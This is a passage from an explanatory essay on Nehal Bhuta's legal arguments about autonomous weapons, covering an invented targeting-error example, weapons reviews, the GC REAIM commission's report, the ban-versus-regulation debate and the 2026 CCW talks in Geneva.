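The definition also turns legal questions into technical ones. When engineers promise that a weapon can tell soldiers from civilians, a lawyer who accepts the definition can answer only "If what the programmers and engineers claim is true, then …". Bhuta and Pantazopoulos argue that this leaves out the earlier question of whether international law sets any standards or procedures for designing, testing and verifying such a weapon, and for authorising its use.

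An invented example shows how much that question covers. Suppose that a system detects 95% of rocket launchers and mistakes 1% of civilian trucks for launchers. An army sends it to an area with 10 launchers and 2,000 civilian trucks:

| Vehicles in the area | Number | Share flagged as launchers | Expected flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket launchers | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |
| Civilian trucks | 2,000 | 1% | 20 |

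The system flags about 29.5 vehicles, and roughly two-thirds of them are civilian trucks. If the area held only 100 trucks, the system would flag one of them by mistake, and about nine in ten flags would be correct. Its error rates are the same in both places, so a lawyer cannot judge it from those rates alone. Someone has to decide where the army may use it and what a commander must know about local traffic before switching it on.

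Testing is also difficult. Engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.05% for nine in ten flags among 2,000 trucks to be correct. The system would have to check about 6,000 civilian trucks without a false alarm before testers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below that figure. The result would hold only if the test trucks resembled those in the war zone, and a software update could invalidate it. The law of armed conflict does not set an acceptable error rate or a minimum number of tests.

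Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions does oblige the states that joined it to review in advance whether a new weapon would be unlawful. Wareham reports that two of the legal experts in Geneva, William Boothby and Eric Talbot Jensen, thought existing law was sufficient and wanted states to concentrate on these reviews. Kathleen Lawand of the International Committee of the Red Cross supported reviews but warned that states might apply the law inconsistently. Brazil's delegates asked whether each country would set its own benchmarks, and India's asked when gradual changes to an existing system make it a new weapon that needs a review. The review requirement is therefore only a partial answer to Bhuta and Pantazopoulos, because each state decides how much proof to demand from its engineers.

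In the chapter before Bhuta and Pantazopoulos's, "The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare: why autonomous weapons systems are unlawful", Lieblich and Benvenisti take a different approach. If the law requires people to exercise judgement over each use of force, better testing cannot make the weapon lawful. In the invented case, engineers might reduce the 20 mistaken flags to one, but nobody would have weighed whether to attack any particular vehicle. This objection concerns legal duty as well as dignity, and it applies even to the perfect machine in the definition that Bhuta and Pantazopoulos criticise.

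Much depends on whether people can exercise that judgement in advance. Israel's delegates argued in Geneva that they can, because humans would design, test and approve each system and decide when to use it, and the machine would only operate as programmed. An officer who studies the traffic in a valley before sending the system in has certainly made a judgement, but it is harder to say that this judgement covers a truck that arrives an hour later.

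## What has he argued about military AI since moving to Edinburgh?

Weapons are only one part of Bhuta's work at Edinburgh. He edited the 2024 collection *Human Rights in Transition* and will convene a research cluster at the Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life. He continued his work on drones in a 2021 talk with Rebecca Mignot-Mahdavi, "Dangerous Proportions", about proportionality in wars with no foreseeable end. In an open-ended campaign against an armed group, it is hard to judge what military advantage any single killing brings, and therefore how much civilian harm would be excessive.

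### The Global Commission

The Dutch government launched GC REAIM in 2023 at a summit on military AI in The Hague. Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired the commission. Edinburgh Law School announced that the Dutch foreign ministry had invited Bhuta to join (*Professor Nehal Bhuta joins the Netherlands’ Global Commission on Responsible AI*, 6 September 2024). In the announcement, he called the existing law on force, hostilities and human rights "indispensable" for military AI, though he expected the technology to pose new challenges to that law.

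In March 2025 more than 20 of the commission's experts met in Edinburgh for two days, with support from the British Foreign Office, according to Edinburgh Law School (2025). The commission finished its work that September, according to HCSS, the think tank in The Hague that served as its secretariat. The commission's final report, *Responsible by Design* (GC REAIM, 2025), came out on 24 September, and the Dutch prime minister presented it to the UN Security Council the same month.

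The chair and 17 commissioners are jointly responsible for the report. Bhuta facilitated one of the workstreams but did not sit on the five-member drafting committee. His colleagues included the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who have both published calls for a ban on autonomous weapons. Another was Michael Horowitz, who had overseen the Pentagon office that rewrote American policy on them. A report agreed by such a mixed group is weak evidence of any one member's views.

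The commission considered every military use of AI, from recruitment to nuclear command. Its central idea, "responsibility by design", is that developers and armed forces should build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the start instead of checking for it at the end.

The commissioners regard existing international law as the foundation but accept that some rules may need clarifying. They doubt that the weapons reviews required by Article 36 are enough, because private companies now do so much of the development. They therefore argue that governments should use purchasing contracts to make companies show early that they have reduced the risks.

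The commissioners also derive a duty to test from states' general obligation to take reasonable care. This partly answers Bhuta and Pantazopoulos's 2016 question of whether international law sets any standards for testing. The commission doesn't say how much testing is enough, but it asks for as much confidence in an AI system as in a comparable system without AI. An army could apply this standard to a missile with a new guidance system, because it has records for the old one. The standard would be harder to apply to a machine that picks out enemy fighters. The nearest comparison is a soldier, so the army would first have to measure how often its soldiers get this wrong.

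GC REAIM holds that legal duties always stay with people and states, and that a state answers for what its systems do. Individuals can commit war crimes with an AI system, but prosecutors must prove their state of mind as in any other case. Command responsibility makes commanders liable for crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about, and the commissioners warn against stretching it to cover machines. They want armed forces to record who is responsible at each stage, log software changes and human interventions, and report incidents.

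One of the commission's three guiding principles assigns ultimate responsibility for critical decisions to "human operators". This is hard to reconcile with the commission's observation that end users may be unable to correct flaws that others built into a system.

The commission did not recommend a ban on autonomous weapons. It noted growing support for a "two-tier" approach, in which states prohibit some systems and regulate the rest, and it quoted a UN advisory body that wanted a red line against relying on AI to select and engage targets autonomously. None of the commission's five core recommendations contains that red line. Only one calls for a legally binding commitment, which is to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even there, the commission would accept national policy declarations, which governments can usually withdraw more easily than leave a treaty.

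Its more detailed guidance goes a little further and proposes a binding agreement to prevent military AI incidents, drawing on the 1972 agreement that reduced dangerous encounters between American and Soviet ships and aircraft. It also mentions a framework convention that states might consider later.

### Bhuta's own position in 2025

In Nature on 29 October 2025, Bhuta told the journalist Nic Fleming that no legal framework deals specifically with autonomy or AI in weapons, but that international humanitarian law still applies. He gave the example of the drones that Ukraine used deep inside Russia in June 2025, which selected and struck targets with the help of machine learning.

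He then described several possible errors. A system might flag too many false targets, treat large numbers of civilian deaths as acceptable in order to kill one suspected soldier, or fail to keep up with a rapidly changing situation and hit civilians or the wrong forces. Bhuta said nobody really knows yet how serious these problems will be, because the technology is immature.

Better sensors could reduce the first and third kinds of error but would not solve the second, which could arise even if the system identified everyone correctly. Proportionality depends on what a particular attack is expected to achieve. An engineer who sets an acceptable number of civilian deaths in advance does not know whether the target will be a lone sentry or the commander of an offensive.

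He next raised concerns about surveillance. Effective systems need huge amounts of data, which can include biometric information, phone calls, emails and records of people's movements. "The more you want to do, the more data you need," he said, so armed forces have an incentive to collect data more intrusively. The incentive probably varies with the target. An army can train a system to recognise tanks using pictures of them, but to find members of an armed group in a city it may want the phone records of everyone who lives there.

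Bhuta also expected responsibility to become harder to assign. Operators might not know when to ignore a system's recommendation, or might not dare to question it, a tendency known as automation bias. He placed responsibility for systematic bias in how a system picks targets somewhere between the developer and the military officials who authorised its use.

Suppose a system regularly mistakes farmers carrying long tools for gunmen and kills them. The developer trained it on too few pictures of farmers, an official approved it after tests in a desert, and an operator had ten seconds to object. All three contributed to the deaths, but perhaps none knew enough to be guilty of a war crime. The state would still be responsible, but a court might have no individual to convict. Bhuta proposes regulating the development and use of such systems, so that people have defined duties before anything goes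 wrong.

He rejected a ban because international law depends on the consent of states, and some might refuse. Even if they accepted a ban, changes in the technology might quickly make it ineffective. He wanted countries to converge on regulatory structures that they accept as effective ways of complying with international law.

Bhuta was fairly hopeful that states would agree on how to govern military AI. He thought the current US administration had abandoned a relatively cautious framework and now rejected what it saw as unnecessary constraints. But he pointed to "190–200 countries" that still wanted global governance, and to China's official support for a human-centred approach. Britain, Australia, France and Germany took a similar position. If states failed to agree, he feared an arms race in which governments rushing to keep up might leave out safeguards.

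### The dispute over a ban

Human Rights Watch, where Bhuta once worked, called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. The organisation doubts that machines could make the judgements that distinction and proportionality require, and points out that they cannot feel compassion, which sometimes stops soldiers from killing. It also argues that there may be nobody a court could fairly punish for an unlawful killing. Bhuta is also worried about responsibility, but he sees it as a reason to regulate the weapons, while Human Rights Watch sees it as one reason to ban them.

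The International Committee of the Red Cross made a narrower proposal in 2021. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately understand and predict. States could keep other autonomous weapons under strict limits, for example on the type of target, the area and the length of the operation. The UN Secretary-General and the committee's president jointly called for new prohibitions and restrictions in October 2023.

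Human Rights Watch now also supports a treaty that combines prohibitions with regulation, so the choice between a ban and regulation is less stark than the question put to Bhuta suggested. A complete ban would cover the automatic guns that defend ships against incoming missiles. More than 40 states have deployed such guns since the 1980s, according to GC REAIM, and the Red Cross proposal would not rule them out. Bhuta's brief answer does not distinguish between a complete ban and a partial one, so it is unclear whether he would oppose a rule against autonomous weapons that target people.

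His argument about consent applies to every treaty. A state that can refuse a ban can also refuse binding regulation, so the argument favours regulation only if more states would accept regulation than a ban. That is plausible, since a government gives up less by agreeing to test a weapon than by agreeing never to own it. Regulation can also begin without a treaty, because any government can tighten its own tests and purchasing contracts, as the commission recommends. But a government can also renounce a weapon on its own, and voluntary rules of either kind have the least effect in the states that do not want them, where the danger is greatest.

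Supporters of a ban can also point out that a treaty may be useful even without the major powers. Human Rights Watch helped lead the campaign for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but most other states did, and the trade in mines shrank. More recent events help Bhuta's case, because they suggest that consent given in peacetime may not last once a state feels threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

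The argument about changing technology depends on how states write the ban. A ban on a result may last longer than a ban on a particular technique, which engineers can replace. In 1995 the parties to the CCW banned laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, before armies had widely adopted them, and the rule applies however the laser works. States could take the same approach to banning autonomous weapons that target people.

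Such a ban would still be much harder to verify. An inspector can recognise a mine, but a software update can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous. GC REAIM describes a Russian drone, the V2U, that can attack targets even after losing contact with its operator. An inspector who watched it in a demonstration with a working radio link might see only a piloted aircraft. This objection is stronger than Bhuta's, but it also counts against any regulation that requires a human to approve each attack.

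The best argument for his approach may be that a ban on autonomous weapons would miss much of the problem. Armed forces also use AI to recommend targets for people to approve or reject. Such systems are reportedly in wide use in Gaza and Ukraine, according to GC REAIM. If an officer approves every recommendation without checking it, a human is still formally in control, and the system may comply with the ban. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Horowitz, presents generals who trust their dashboards too much as a greater danger than killer drones. Regulating training and testing could address that excessive trust, and states could do this alongside a partial ban.

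### What happened in 2026

Bhuta had hoped that states would agree, but several setbacks soon followed. The third summit on military AI was held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4–5 February 2026, with members of the former commission taking part, according to HCSS. The United States and China did not sign its declaration, although it was not legally binding and both had endorsed the first summit's declaration in 2023. China's failure to sign is particularly awkward for Bhuta's argument because he had cited its public statements as a hopeful sign, though he cautioned that they were only official statements.

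The US government's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, supports his description of US policy. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute also illustrates his point about the missing legal framework, because no law specifically prohibits fully autonomous weapons and a promise to stay within the law therefore does not rule them out. The restriction came from a supplier, and a government can look for another supplier.

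The most important test came at the CCW review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Travers (2026) explained beforehand in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* that the parties were to discuss what could form the basis of a future instrument on autonomous weapons. More than 100 states wanted new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a *Guardian* report. But the CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

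Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and, after an all-night final session, refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Løvold (2026) wrote in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the states instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They did not settle its contents or whether it would be binding. As his title indicates, Løvold also holds the United States responsible. The talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

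Bhuta was right that some states would refuse to consent. But Russia refused even to open negotiations, before states had settled which weapons a treaty would prohibit and which it would only regulate. Parts of the draft the expert group had produced by May 2025 merely restated existing duties, such as the duty to review new weapons, so giving up on a ban might not have been enough to win Russia's agreement. But the draft's supporters also wanted prohibitions, so Russia's refusal does not show how it would have responded to a proposal for regulation alone.

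He was also right that most countries still want international rules. Many wanted a binding treaty, which goes further than the voluntary convergence the commission mainly proposed. They could now negotiate one outside the CCW, as other governments did with mines. Russia could not veto that treaty, but Russia, the United States and China could all refuse to join it. It could still bind more than 100 states and put pressure on the rest, though it would not by itself stop the arms race that Bhuta fears.
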